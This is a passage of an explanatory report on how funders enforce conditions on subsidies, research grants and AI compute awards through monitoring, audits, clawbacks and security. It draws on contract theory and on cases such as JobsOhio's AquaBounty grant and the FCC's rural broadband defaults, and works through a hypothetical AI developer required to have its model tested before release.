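# Clawbacks and Monitoring: Enforcing Conditions on Subsidies, Grants and AI Licences

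## What conditional funding is and what a funder can check

Conditional funding is money, tax relief or another resource that a funder gives on conditions the recipient must meet. States and cities use it to attract employers, research agencies use it to pay for science, and some governments now give computing power to artificial intelligence (AI) companies on similar terms. The funder often cannot tell whether the recipient has met the conditions. It can gather information on the recipient while the work is under way (monitoring), withhold part of the award until it has checked compliance (a holdback), or reclaim money it has already paid if the recipient breaches a condition (a clawback).

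American job subsidies have long included clawbacks. In *Clawbacks and the Administration of Economic Development Policy in the Midwest*, Peters (1993) found that they were fairly common in the Midwest's major grant and loan programmes. But the programmes administered them very differently, and their directors agreed little on how to judge whether a firm had delivered the promised jobs.

### Three conditional awards

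In August 2021 JobsOhio, Ohio's privately run development body, paid $1 million to AquaBounty Technologies, which planned to farm genetically engineered salmon in the village of Pioneer. According to ProPublica's *Ohio Jobs Program Wants Its Money Back*, the grant depended on new jobs, and the project came with a promise of 112. AquaBounty also had to invest $222 million and reach a payroll above $5.4 million by the end of 2026, then maintain those commitments through 2028. Construction stalled less than two years after the payment, with roughly 30% of the plant built, and JobsOhio has now demanded its money back. At the end of September 2026 the company had three employees, $122,255 in cash, some unsold equipment, the land and the unfinished building.

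Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) awards research grants through its Alignment Project programme for work on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. Under DSIT's *Grant Funding Agreement*, the standard contract for these awards, the department pays a research group in instalments tied to listed deliverables, and the group reports every month on agreed performance measures. If the department finds progress unsatisfactory, it may stop paying and demand back all or part of what it has paid.

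The third award involves no cash. Sovereign AI, a British government fund for AI startups, offers each successful applicant up to 1 million GPU hours on the national AI supercomputers (a GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the chip that does most of the computation in training an AI model). Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* lists four selection criteria: relevance to British capability, a path to growth, technical quality and a real need for computing power. Recipients undergo due diligence and must obey the law, but the published offer includes no condition that they test a model before releasing it. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports over 200 applications in three months, for more than 67 million GPU hours. Some were to build frontier models, meaning models at the leading edge of capability. A funder can't take back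 GPU hours that have already been used, but it can cut off the unused hours or reclaim the value of the used ones in money.

### Hidden information and hidden action

Economists treat such awards as dealings between a principal (the funder) and an agent (the recipient) who knows more. In *The Economics of Agency*, Arrow (1984) separated two versions of the problem. Under hidden information, the agent has observed something the principal has not, such as its own costs or prospects. Under hidden action, the principal cannot observe something the agent does, typically how hard it works. The older names, adverse selection and moral hazard, come from insurance, and Arrow thought they properly fit only special cases.

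Hidden information distorts the terms of an award before any work begins. Arrow's example is a planned economy, where factories have reason to conceal how much they can produce because a modest target is easier to meet. Similarly, a firm that already expects to hire 300 people has reason to promise only 200 when it negotiates a job subsidy. The funder will later record full compliance, even though the condition had no effect on hiring.

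A funder can learn some of this by offering a choice of terms. Arrow gives the example of a monopoly utility that cannot tell heavy users from light ones. It sells a large package and a small one, priced so that each kind of customer prefers the package meant for it. The utility has to give heavy users a better deal than if it could identify them, which lowers its profit. It profits most by making the small package smaller than would be efficient. A funder could likewise offer a large award with a demanding target and a small award with an easy one. Stronger firms would choose the demanding target only if the extra money made it worthwhile.

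Hidden action would be harmless if results gave it away. They do not, Arrow points out, because the agent's action affects the outcome without fully determining it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), its account of the work behind that year's economics prize, puts this in one line:

π = b(a) + ε

Here π is the result the principal sees, a is the agent's action, b(a) is what that action contributes on average, and ε is luck. A low π may mean the agent was lazy or unlucky. AquaBounty faced regulatory trouble, opposition from environmentalists and its own business difficulties, and a funder cannot tell from the unfinished plant alone how much each contributed.

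Conditions are also expensive when the result depends partly on luck. In the Academy's model, a payment t that varies with the result costs a cautious agent ½ · r · Var(t), where r measures the agent's dislike of risk and Var(t) is the variance of the payment. The agent will not sign unless the expected payment covers that cost. Bengt Holmström, one of the two prizewinners, showed in 1979 that a further fact is worth writing into the contract if and only if it gives information about the agent's action that the result does not. Hiring at other firms in the same industry is a good candidate, since it helps to distinguish the effects of a bad year from those of bad management. Most of the programme directors in Peters's study wanted to consider business risk when deciding whether to apply a clawback, which is a rough, discretionary version of the same adjustment.

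### What a funder can see and what it can prove

A funder that learns what the recipient did may still be unable to enforce the condition, because it must also convince a court or other third party. A fact is verifiable if the funder can prove it to such a party, and merely visible if only the people involved can recognise it. The Academy gives the example of a researcher hired to develop a new technology. Nobody can specify the invention in advance, and afterwards it may be impossible to prove its quality or its effect on profit. An experienced research manager may know that a project has drifted but have no evidence to show a judge.

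Much of the economic theory of incomplete contracts rests on this gap between what the parties observe and what courts can verify. *Incomplete Contracts and the Courts* notes that critics have challenged this assumption and that economists still disagree over whether and why contracts are incomplete. It is probably safer for a funder to think of proof as something that costs money. Arrow lists the cost of verifying which terms apply among the reasons real contracts stay simple, and a fact that nobody would pay to prove for a £50,000 grant may be well worth proving for a £50 million one.

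Contract drafters can get around the gap by making the condition depend on the funder's judgment. Under DSIT's agreement, a default occurs when the recipient fails, "in the Authority's opinion", to make satisfactory progress. The department then has to show that it held that opinion, which is much easier than showing that the research went badly, though a court would presumably still expect the opinion to be honest. The recipient bears the risk of a mistaken or unfair judgment. Drafters can also reserve powers that require no proof of fault. Either side may end the agreement on 30 working days' notice, and after a review the department may cut the grant for the remaining period. This fits the other half of the Academy's account, the work of Oliver Hart, in which the right to decide substitutes for a reward that the parties cannot specify in the contract.

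### Inputs, procedures and results

How hard a condition is to check depends on what it covers. Conditions on inputs, especially spending, are the easiest, because purchases leave invoices that an independent accountant can read. The public grant for Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer, shows how checks on spending differ from checks on results. According to the University of Bristol's *Schedule 1*, which reproduces part of the grant terms, the funder may inspect financial records and ask for an account certified by an independent professional auditor. To assess the project's outputs and impacts, the funder starts from information the university itself supplies, which the funder can request for up to seven years after the grant ends.

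Procedural conditions require the recipient to take certain steps, such as starting work by a date, following a security protocol or letting an outsider test a product. These steps usually leave a dated record that the funder can ask for. The record is better evidence that a step was taken than of how well it was done. A signed test report, for example, shows that somebody ran a test, but judging whether the test could have found any problems takes expertise.

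Conditions on results come closest to what the funder wants, and how well it can check them depends heavily on drafting. Great British Energy, a publicly owned energy company, defines a full-time job in its *Indicative Grant Funding Agreement Terms and Conditions* (2026) as at least 30 hours a week, and counts two part-time jobs of at least 15 hours as one. A "created job" must be permanent and a net increase, and cannot be an old job under a new title or one moved from another site. The recipient must keep the jobs for a stated retention period. The funder can check nearly all of this against payroll records. The same terms also recognise a "safeguarded job", an existing post that the recipient would have lost within 12 months without the grant. Payroll records can't show what would have happened without the grant, so this part of the definition rests on a forecast that the recipient is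 best placed to shape.

A breach can be easy to identify when the condition is a simple count with a deadline. Massachusetts gives life sciences firms tax incentives tied to headcount targets. BioSpace's *17 companies expected to create 400+ Massachusetts jobs add under 50* (2026) reports that 17 recipients with a combined target of 426 jobs had added a net 41 by the end of 2025. Under the agency's policy, firms that miss their targets leave the programme and return the incentives. AI companies also receive subsidies with such conditions. The agenda for the *California Competes Committee Meeting* (2026), held on 2 December by GO-Biz, California's business development office, listed a $35 million tax credit for Nscale, a data centre and AI company, tied to a net increase of 693 employees and about $114 million of investment.

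### The proxy problem

A condition that a funder can check usually stands in for a goal that it cannot. Michigan, for example, counts jobs because it wants a stronger economy. According to Michigan Public's *Michigan's largest corporate subsidies create tiny fraction of promised jobs, report says* (2026), the Mackinac Center, a libertarian-leaning research group, examined the state's eight largest recent subsidy deals and found about 600 jobs so far out of more than 20,000 expected. The state's development agency called the study false and misleading, partly because Ford has until spring 2028 to create its 1,700 jobs. The agency has a point about breach, since Ford's deadline has not passed. The economist Michael Hicks objected that the count is of gross jobs, so it includes workers who merely moved from one employer to another. His objection would apply even if every firm met its target.

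A poor proxy can also change what the recipient does. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing and teach whatever the test covered instead. Both can be right, because rewarding one task increases total effort but also takes effort away from other tasks that compete for the same time.

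The model makes this exact. An agent divides its effort between a task the principal can measure and one it cannot. The principal pays α₁ for each unit of the measured result, and the best rate, provided that the agent does some of both tasks, is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r·σ₁²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which the cost of extra effort on each task rises, r is again the agent's dislike of risk, and σ₁² is the variance of the measurement error. C₁₂ is the amount by which work on one task raises the cost of more work on the other. If the tasks compete, C₁₂ is positive, and the best reward for the measured task falls as the unmeasured task grows more valuable. It can fall to zero even when the measurement is perfect. If work on one task lowers the cost of work on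 the other, C₁₂ is negative, and the principal should reward the measured task more strongly than if the tasks were unrelated.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's first proposition covers an extreme case, in which a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not how much care the builder takes, and the job is worthless without care. The builder will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and does not mind how it is divided between speed and care, so a homeowner who pays a fixed fee can ask for a sensible mix. If the homeowner adds even a small bonus for punctuality, the builder puts all effort into speed and the homeowner gets nothing of value. The best contract therefore contains no incentive, even if the builder is indifferent to risk.

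How far this applies to grants depends on whether the recipient would do useful work unprompted. A research group that chose its own topic very likely would. A company that expects no benefit from the funded task may do nothing in return for a fixed payment. If so, a crude condition is better than none, as long as the measured task has some value by itself.

Where rewards work badly, a funder can use restrictions instead. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a principal can encourage a task it cannot measure by limiting the activities that compete with it. Grant contracts contain many such limits. The access principles in the University of Bristol's terms rule out commercial use of Isambard-AI, and Alignment Project researchers may not spend the grant on lobbying. Each rule prevents another use of the resource, though neither measures the quality of the research.

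### When a funder can act

A funder's main defence against hidden information is to screen applicants before payment. The British government's *Cloud access call* (2026) offered small companies up to £400,000 of cloud computing per project. Ineligible firms were rejected first, then applicants were checked to see that they had completed certain business data, and finally each project was scored on national benefit, impact, deliverability and the difference that public support would make. The last criterion helps identify firms that would have gone ahead without support, although the assessors had to rely largely on the firms' own applications.

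During the work, the funder can monitor the recipient and can divide the award into milestone payments, which it releases when the recipient has shown a specified intermediate result. DSIT does both. It reviews each grant monthly, and before it pays a claim it must be satisfied that the recipient has already done and paid for the work. Monitoring is much weaker for the cloud credits, whose recipients are invited to surveys and interviews about their progress and may withdraw from the evaluation at any point. The government may learn a good deal about the programme this way, but it has little leverage over a recipient that wants to conceal a problem.

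After the work or the payment, the funder can carry out a retrospective audit, which checks whether the recipient met the conditions, and follow it with a clawback. DSIT's recipients must provide independent assurance on their spending within six months of the end of each financial year, and the department may audit them for up to seven years after the agreement ends. It may demand repayment within 30 days, and an unpaid demand becomes a civil debt. Waiting lets the funder see more of the results, but it also gives the recipient time to spend the money. JobsOhio paid in 2021 against targets for 2026. The recoverable amount, which is the sum it can actually collect, may now be well below the $1 million it is owed.

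### A running example

A hypothetical case can be used to compare these instruments. An AI developer receives $10 million on condition that independent evaluators test its new model for dangerous abilities and failures before release. Releasing the model without that test would be a breach, and would save the developer $2 million in fees, staff time and delay.

The funder cannot watch the developer prepare for release, so those preparations are a hidden action. It can pay for an audit of the contracts, test records and release dates. The audit can miss a breach, for instance because the records describe a test of an earlier version of the model. It can also wrongly find a breach when the developer complied but kept poor files.

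| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Award | $10 million |
| Developer's saving from a breach | $2 million |
| Cost to the funder of one audit | $0.2 million |
| Detection rate (probability that an audit finds a breach that took place) | 60% |
| False alarm rate (probability that an audit reports a breach by a developer that complied) | 5% |

Two quantities are not yet fixed. The funder chooses the audit rate, which is the probability that it audits this developer. The recoverable amount depends on how much of the $10 million the developer still has when the funder demands repayment. Together with the figures in the table, these quantities determine whether the threat of a clawback outweighs the $2 million the developer would save by breaching.

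The condition is procedural, so a funder can check it more easily than a requirement that the model be safe, but it is only a proxy for safety. A developer could pass every audit by hiring lenient evaluators or by moving its own safety staff onto preparing for the outside test. The example assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a test, so it doesn't address the harder question of which safety commitments a funder can check at all.

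## Setting the size of a clawback

A clawback deters a breach only if the recipient expects to lose more by breaching than it would save, and a funder can calculate when this is the case.

### The deterrence condition

Let q be the audit rate, d the detection rate, e the false alarm rate, R the recoverable amount and S the recipient's saving from a breach. A recipient that breaches saves S, but loses R if the funder audits it and the audit finds the breach. Its average gain is therefore S − q·d·R. A recipient that complies saves nothing and can still lose R to a false alarm, so its average loss is q·e·R. Complying pays when

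−q·e·R ≥ S − q·d·R

which rearranges to

q·(d − e)·R ≥ S

False alarms weaken deterrence because they take away part of the reward for complying. If audits flagged honest and dishonest recipients equally often, no clawback, however large, would change behaviour.

In the running example, d − e is 0.55 and S is $2 million. If the funder can recover the whole $10 million, it needs an audit rate of at least 2 / (0.55 × 10), or about 36%. Halving the recoverable amount doubles the minimum audit rate.

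| Recoverable amount | Lowest audit rate that deters | Average audit cost | Chance that a compliant developer loses the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 36% | $73,000 | 1.8% |
| $5 million | 73% | $145,000 | 3.6% |
| $3.6 million | 100% | $200,000 | 5% |
| Less than $3.6 million | None | – | – |

A clawback deters a developer only up to the amount the funder can collect, whatever sum the contract states. A developer that would owe $10 million but has only $3 million left gains by skipping a required test that costs more than $3 million, even if it is certain that the funder will audit it.

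The condition assumes that the developer is indifferent to risk and has nothing else to lose. A developer that worries about its reputation or its next award needs less auditing, and one that expects the funder to forgive the debt needs more.

### Rare checks and large penalties

Since deterrence depends on the audit rate multiplied by the recoverable amount, a funder could save on audits by raising the penalty. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, worked out this argument for law enforcement in general. He wrote the social loss from offences as

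L = D(O) + C(p, O) + b·p·f·O

Here O is the number of offences, D the net damage they do, C the cost of catching and convicting offenders, p the probability of conviction and f the punishment. The factor b is the cost to society of each unit of punishment. It is about zero for a fine, because somebody receives the money, and well above zero for prison.

Offenders who are indifferent to risk respond only to p multiplied by f. If the state halves p and doubles f, the number of offences stays the same and enforcement costs less. The loss is therefore smallest when p is close to zero and f is very large. The argument is stronger for offenders who dislike risk, because the uncertainty also deters them. It fails for offenders who like risk. Becker thought the evidence on American felonies suggested that offenders do like risk, because crime seemed to respond more to the probability of conviction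 than to the severity of the sentence.

In the running example, a $100 million penalty would lower the necessary audit rate to 3.6% and the average audit cost to about $7,000. But a clawback recovers only what the funder gave, so a penalty that large needs a separate clause and a recipient able to pay it. Becker also mentioned that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are severe, which would lower p when the scheme depends on it.

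### Recipients who cannot pay

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied people and firms whose liabilities exceed their assets. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because $30,000 is all they can lose. As a result, they take too little care and engage in risky activities they would avoid if they had to pay for all the harm. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. For a funder, the equivalent is an applicant with few assets that accepts an award it will probably fail to deliver on.

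The problem is less severe when careful behaviour removes liability. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for any harm it causes, and in Shavell's model its care rises gradually with its assets. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took too little care, and it takes full care once its assets reach a certain level, which is lower than the possible harm. A clawback for failing to run a test resembles the negligence rule, so $3.6 million can be enough to protect a $10 million award. A clawback that applies whenever promised jobs fail to appear, whatever the firm did, is closer to strict liability.

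Differences in wealth also weaken the case for the largest possible penalty. Polinsky and Shavell (1991), in *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals*, showed that the best fine is generally below the wealth of the richest people and may be below that of most. The running example suggests why. Suppose some developers could repay $10 million and others only $5 million, and the funder cannot tell them apart. To deter the poorer ones, it has to audit all of them at a rate of 73%. At that rate a $5 million clawback also deters the richer ones, so taking $5 million more from them would only make false alarms more expensive.

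### The cost to honest recipients

At the lowest audit rate that deters, a compliant recipient's average loss from false alarms is e·S/(d − e), which is about $182,000 in every row of the running example's table. Replacing audits with larger penalties, as Becker suggested, therefore doesn't change the average cost of false alarms to compliant developers, but it concentrates that cost on fewer of them. With $10 million at stake, a compliant developer has a 1.8% chance of losing it all; with $5 million at stake, the chance is 3.6%. The variance of the loss is about twice as high with the larger stake, so a cautious recipient would want more compensation for the risk.

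Some good applicants will decline the money rather than risk a large clawback. The risk deters a solvent developer, which would have to pay in full after a mistaken audit, more than one that expects to have spent everything by then. Raising the penalty can therefore leave the funder with worse applicants. More accurate audits avoid this. Reducing the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would cut the average loss from $182,000 to about $34,000 and slightly lower the audit rate the funder needs.

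### Choosing recipients when penalties are limited

Funders also rely on applicants' claims about themselves when they decide whom to fund. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) models a funder with one prize and several applicants, each of whom privately knows how much value it would produce. The funder awards the prize based on their claims and then learns the winner's true value. If the claim was false, the funder can destroy a share c of the winner's benefit. That share is below one because the winner has already enjoyed part of the award, or because the funder may fail to detect the lie or recover the money in court.

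If the funder gives the prize to whoever claims the most, an applicant with a low value has almost no chance of winning honestly. It does better to claim the maximum and keep what is left of the prize after the penalty. Once weak applicants exaggerate, average ones have to do the same, and then strong ones. Everybody claims the maximum, so the funder is in effect choosing at random.

To keep weak applicants honest, the funder must give them a reasonable chance of winning. If g(x) measures the chance of an applicant with value x, and g(b) that of the best possible applicant, honesty requires

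g(x) ≥ (1 − c)·g(b)

The right-hand side is what a liar can expect to get, which is the best applicant's chance of winning multiplied by the share of the prize left after the expected penalty. Suppose the funder audited every winner, caught 60% of false claims and recovered the full award each time. Then c would be 0.6, and the weakest applicant's chance of winning would need to be at least 40% of the strongest applicant's. If the funder audited only 36% of winners, c would be about 0.22, and the minimum would rise to 78%.

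With many applicants, the best rule is a weighted lottery. The funder sets a threshold, shortlists everyone who claims to be above it and a random fraction of the others, and draws the winner from the shortlist. With few applicants and a heavy enough penalty, the funder can be more selective by accepting claims only within a limited range and picking the highest, breaking ties at random. This rule distinguishes between applicants in the middle of the range but not between those at the top or bottom.

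The improvement over random choice is modest. If applicants' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, choosing at random gives an average of 0.50. With c at 0.6, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's formula gives about 0.61, while a funder that could recognise the best of ten applicants would average about 0.91. Two applicants are enough to reach 0.61, and attracting more does not raise it, because each weak applicant's chance shrinks as the pool grows and the strong applicants' chances must shrink in proportion.

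A public agency may find it hard to defend a rule that deliberately funds some weak applicants. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk suggest that agencies can achieve much the same effect by sorting applications into broad categories, giving each category a budget and drawing lots within it. Checking claims before the award would be more powerful, because the funder could then withhold the whole prize from a liar.

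Funders that make many awards can also penalise a recipient by withholding later ones. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) studies a planner that can audit winners but cannot revoke awards or impose fines, so it must punish false claims in later rounds. Under the paper's mechanism, the total loss from misallocation stays below a fixed limit however many rounds there are, while the expected number of audits grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The threat of losing later awards does not deter a recipient that does not expect to apply again.

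### Full or proportional repayment

Two American courts have enforced full repayment against companies that had kept most of their bargain. A 2015 article on the website of the law firm Kutak Rock, written from the business side, describes both cases. In 1999 the glassmaker Owens-Brockway agreed to keep and expand its plant in Charlotte, Michigan, in return for a 12-year property tax abatement. It stopped production in 2010, after more than ten years, and the city demanded all the abated tax. The contract called this sum liquidated damages, meaning compensation that the parties fix in advance. A court can strike out such a clause if the sum is really a penalty. The Michigan Court of Appeals upheld the clause, reasoning that the economic effect of an early departure would be hard to measure.

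In the other case, the city of Westlake, Ohio, had given VWS a 15-year abatement, and VWS closed its facility after 11 years. The trial court held that the closure only released the city from its own obligations. The Ohio Court of Appeals reversed and required full repayment, because it regarded the company's presence for the whole term as the essential purpose of the agreement.

The article objects that the repayment grew as the harm shrank. Under such a clause, a company owes the most if it closes the day before the agreement expires, when the city has lost almost nothing. The article proposes several defences, including the doctrine of substantial performance, under which a court treats a nearly completed contract as performed and deducts damages for the unfinished part.

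Suppose a funder pays G in advance for T years of operation, and staying costs the company k a year more than leaving. With m years left, leaving saves the company k·m. Assume the funder always detects a closure, which is easy to see, and can always collect. Having to repay all of G deters the company from leaving when G ≥ k·m. If the company repays only the share for the years it missed, G·m/T, the condition becomes G/T ≥ k. This condition doesn't depend on m, so proportional repayment deters departure at every date or at none.

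Suppose a company receives a grant of $12 million on condition that it stays for 12 years. If staying costs the company $0.8 million a year, proportional repayment is enough to deter it from leaving at any point, and full repayment merely gives the funder a windfall. If staying costs $1.5 million a year, proportional repayment never deters it, while full repayment does once eight years or fewer remain. Tax abatements such as those in Charlotte and Westlake have a further weakness. The benefit builds up year by year, so a company that leaves early has little to repay, even though it saves the most by leaving.

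Proportional repayment can also fail when a recipient skips part of a task. If the AI developer skips a quarter of the required test, saves $0.5 million and owes $2.5 million, the funder still needs an audit rate of 36%. But if that quarter accounts for most of the delay and skipping it saves $1.5 million, the formula gives a rate above 100%, so no amount of auditing would deter the developer. The repayment should therefore depend on how much the developer saves, which may be far out of proportion to the amount of work it skips.

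The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, sets clawbacks on a sliding scale in its Rural Digital Opportunity Fund (RDOF), which pays internet providers to serve rural areas. The FCC's *Connect America Fund* (2026), an order in a dispute over repayment, sets out what a provider owes if it misses its final construction target at the end of the sixth year.

| Share of required locations served | Repayment for each unserved location | Additional repayment |
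|---|---|---|
| 95% to under 100% | 1.25 × average support per location | None |
| 90% to under 95% | 1.5 × average support per location | 5% of total support in the state |
| Under 90% | 1.75 × average support per location | 10% of total support in the state |

A multiple above one makes up for the chance that a provider escapes repayment. If a provider saves exactly the support for a location by not serving it, a multiple of 1.25 deters as long as the chance of repayment is at least 80%. A multiple of 1.75 deters down to a chance of about 57%, even without the additional repayment. The drawback is that the amount owed jumps between bands, so a small counting error near a boundary can double the bill. A provider with 1,000 locations and $1,000 of support for each would owe $62,500 for missing 50 locations and $126,500 for missing 51.

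### Interest, time limits and excuses

A clawback without interest gives the recipient a free loan. If the developer normally borrows at 8% a year, repaying $10 million five years after a breach is equivalent to losing only about $6.8 million at the time of the breach. The necessary audit rate therefore rises from 36% to about 53%. Charging interest at the developer's own borrowing rate brings it back to 36%.

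The liability period has to last long enough for a breach to come to light. In the running example, it should run past the model's release, however long that takes, because there can be no breach before then. A longer period gives auditors more time, but it also means the recipient could owe money for longer, which may deter lenders and good applicants. The funder can set different periods for different conditions. For instance, it could end the developer's liability for the test a year after release but keep the right to reclaim misspent money for longer.

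Recipients usually want to be excused for breaches caused by events beyond their control. Area Development's *Clawback Provisions* (2017), a trade magazine's advice to companies, recommends a force majeure clause, which suspends obligations after events such as hurricanes. It also suggests letting companies count wages above target in good years towards later years' targets, and letting them put a project on hold. Such terms protect honest recipients from bad luck and make an award more attractive, but dishonest recipients can also use them to contest a clawback. If excuses succeed for a quarter of the breaches that audits find, the effective detection rate falls from 60% to 45%, and the necessary audit rate rises from 36% to 50%.

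The FCC's treatment of Savage Communications shows how a funder can limit the excuses it accepts. In 2021 Savage won approval for about $6.1 million over ten years to serve 4,541 locations in Minnesota. In November 2025 it gave up areas containing 1,310 of them and asked the FCC to waive or reduce the repayment. One of its reasons was that the state had refused permission to build across land that overlapped a burial ground. The FCC had previously named failure to obtain a right of way as a possible ground for relief, but it refused Savage because every bidder had certified that it was responsible for investigating such obstacles, and Savage had not shown that it did so properly.

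Frontier, a provider in an earlier programme, had received more time after a similar problem, but it had given no such certification and had believed in good faith that it already held the necessary rights. Frontier also still had to build, whereas Savage wanted to leave. The FCC added that other companies might have bid differently if they had known that repayment was negotiable. Waiving repayment afterwards can therefore be unfair to applicants who allowed for that risk in their bids and lost.

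### Security for repayment

A funder worried that a recipient may become insolvent can ask for security before it pays. A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay the funder on demand. A surety bond is a similar promise from an insurer, which often investigates a claim before paying. In escrow, a neutral third party holds the cash. A parent guarantee makes the recipient's owner liable for the debt. According to Shavell, extending liability to another party reduces risk to the extent that the party has assets at stake and can control what the recipient does.

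Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that compulsory liability insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it, because careful clients pay lower premiums. When they cannot, insurance weakens the incentive to take care, because the insurer bears the loss and the premium leaves the client with less of its own money at risk. An insurer could probably check that an AI developer had booked an outside test, but would find it much harder to judge whether the developer had prepared for it honestly.

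Security also keeps some worthwhile recipients out. In Shavell's 2005 model, a minimum asset requirement excludes poor people whose activity would do more good than harm. The best requirement in the model is always below the full harm the activity could cause. Lowering it slightly from that level admits worthwhile participants, and the others it admits have almost enough at stake to behave well.

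To apply the same reasoning to the running example, suppose the developer has no assets the funder could seize, and a bank charges 2% of the secured sum for a letter of credit. Securing $10 million costs $200,000 in fees and requires audits costing $73,000 on average. Securing only $3.6 million costs about $73,000 in fees and $200,000 in audits. The cheapest choice is to secure about $6 million with an audit rate of 60%, at a total cost of about $241,000. Becker's argument for ever larger penalties does not hold here because each extra dollar of credible penalty adds to the bank's fee.

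### Letters of credit in the rural broadband programme

RDOF awarded its subsidies through a reverse auction, in which providers competed to serve areas for the least support. USAC, the non-profit company that administers the money, reports on its *Rural Digital Opportunity Fund* page that the 2020 auction awarded $9.2 billion to 180 winning bidders. Once the FCC gave notice that it was ready to authorise a winner's support, the winner had ten business days to obtain a letter of credit. FCC guidance required the letter to cover at least the first year of support.

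The letters of credit are easy to enforce because the funder gets the money without first proving a breach in court, and a recipient that disagrees has to sue. Under the template in USAC's *RDOF Sample Letter of Credit Evergreen*, the bank must pay "at sight", when USAC presents a demand and a signed certificate. In RDOF, USAC draws on the letter if a provider has not repaid within six months. Under the rule for sister programmes in Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands, which FindLaw reproduces, a letter from the responsible FCC official is enough evidence of default to draw the entire sum.

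Providers complained that the letters of credit tied up capital they needed for construction. The FCC's *Connect America Fund et al* (2025), a set of rule changes, let them reduce a letter to one year's support once they had served 10% of their locations by the end of the second year. One provider, GeoLinks, objected that 10% was too little to justify the reduction. The FCC disagreed, but it required USAC to verify the construction first. It also widened the choice of banks to the more than 4,000 federally insured American banks that regulators class as "well capitalized".

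The reduction did not change how much a defaulting provider owes, so a large part of the debt can be unsecured. Suppose a provider has received six years of equal payments and has served 80% of its locations. Under the sliding scale, it owes about 2.1 years' support for the unserved locations, based on the six years it has received. It also owes 10% of all the support authorised over ten years, which adds another year's worth. The total is about 3.1 years' support. The letter of credit covers one year, and the FCC has to collect the rest from the company.

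Fierce Network, citing a study by the Benton Institute for Broadband & Society, reports that by 2025 providers had defaulted on $3.3 billion of the programme's $9.2 billion, affecting 1.9 million of about 5.2 million locations. In Missouri, defaults covered 51% of the funding, according to the Benton Institute's *New Dataset Reveals Impact of RDOF Defaults on Each State*.

Most of these losses are weak evidence about whether letters of credit work, because a bidder that fails the FCC's review never has to provide one. Community Networks' *Worries Mount Rural Digital Opportunity Fund Default Money Will Be Wasted* attributes $2.5 billion of the defaults to Starry, Starlink and LTD Broadband. The telecoms blog POTs and PANs' *RDOF Defaults* points out that the two biggest defaults resulted from the FCC's own decisions, including its finding that Starlink was too slow. LTD, which had won $1.3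 billion, could not convince the FCC that it could build on that scale, according to Community Networks' *FCC Rejects Broader Relief For Growing List Of RDOF Defaulters*.

The letters came too late to discourage unrealistic bids. Starry won $268.9 million, gave up all its winning bids in late 2022 and announced a few months later that it would file for bankruptcy. A fine does little to deter a company in that position. Requiring every bidder to post security before the auction would have put their money at risk earlier, but it would also have kept out some small providers.

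The FCC has also fined providers that defaulted. POTs and PANs' *Continuing RDOF Defaults* (2025) lists fines of $732,000 for Etheric Communications, which defaulted on 244 locations, and $21.7 million for GigFire, formerly LTD, which defaulted on 7,238. Both fines are about $3,000 a location. The blog estimated that, at that rate, CenturyLink would be fined $123 million for its own default and would have to return about $65 million in support.

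Defaults have continued, and the later ones do damage that repayment does not cover. In January 2026, Broadband Breakfast's *RDOF Default Leaves Some Rural Areas Without BEAD Path* reported that an Arkansas cooperative had given up 13 areas. Another federal scheme, the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) programme, might have paid a different company to serve them. But as Telecompetitor's *RDOF Defaults Keep Coming* explains, some defaults came after officials had approved the lists of eligible locations. The households affected have therefore missed both programmes, even though the government can recover its subsidy from the provider.

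## Deciding how often to audit and how far to trust the result

An audit rate of 36% deters the AI developer in the running example only if the developer believes the funder will keep to it. The funder also has to decide which recipients to audit and how much weight to give an auditor's report, which may be wrong.

### Choosing which claims to check

*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies a contract between an investor and the owner of a project whose return only the owner can see. An audit reveals the return exactly but costs money, which economists call costly state verification. The two sides agree in advance which reported returns will trigger an audit and how much the owner pays in each case.

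The owner must pay the same fixed sum for every report that does not trigger an audit, because otherwise it would always choose whichever of those reports required the smallest payment. When a report triggers an audit, the payment and the cost of the audit must total less than that fixed sum, or the owner would rather pay the sum and avoid the audit. If the contract cannot leave audits to chance, the best one audits every return below a cutoff and none above it. In an ordinary loan, similarly, the borrower pays a fixed amount and the lenders go through its books only if it defaults. A funder could treat clawbacks the same way, by accepting repayment without questions and examining only the recipients that claim an excuse for not repaying.

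Auditing every report of a poor result would still be wasteful. In Townsend's example, an owner who falsely reports a low return loses everything if an audit is certain. A smaller expected loss would be enough to keep the owner honest, so the audit can be made a little less likely, which saves part of its cost. Suppose a company owes a funder $3 million if its project succeeds and nothing if it fails, and must pay $10 million if an audit exposes a false report of failure. If audits are perfectly accurate and the company is indifferent to risk, auditing 30% of reported failures is enough.

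Mookherjee and Png (1989) showed in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* that random audits are best in very general circumstances, and that the auditing body should reward the people it audits and finds truthful. A reward helps because it gives honest recipients something that dishonest ones are less likely to get. If the funder in the running example pays a bonus B after every clean audit, the deterrence condition becomes

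q·(d − e)·(R + B) ≥ S

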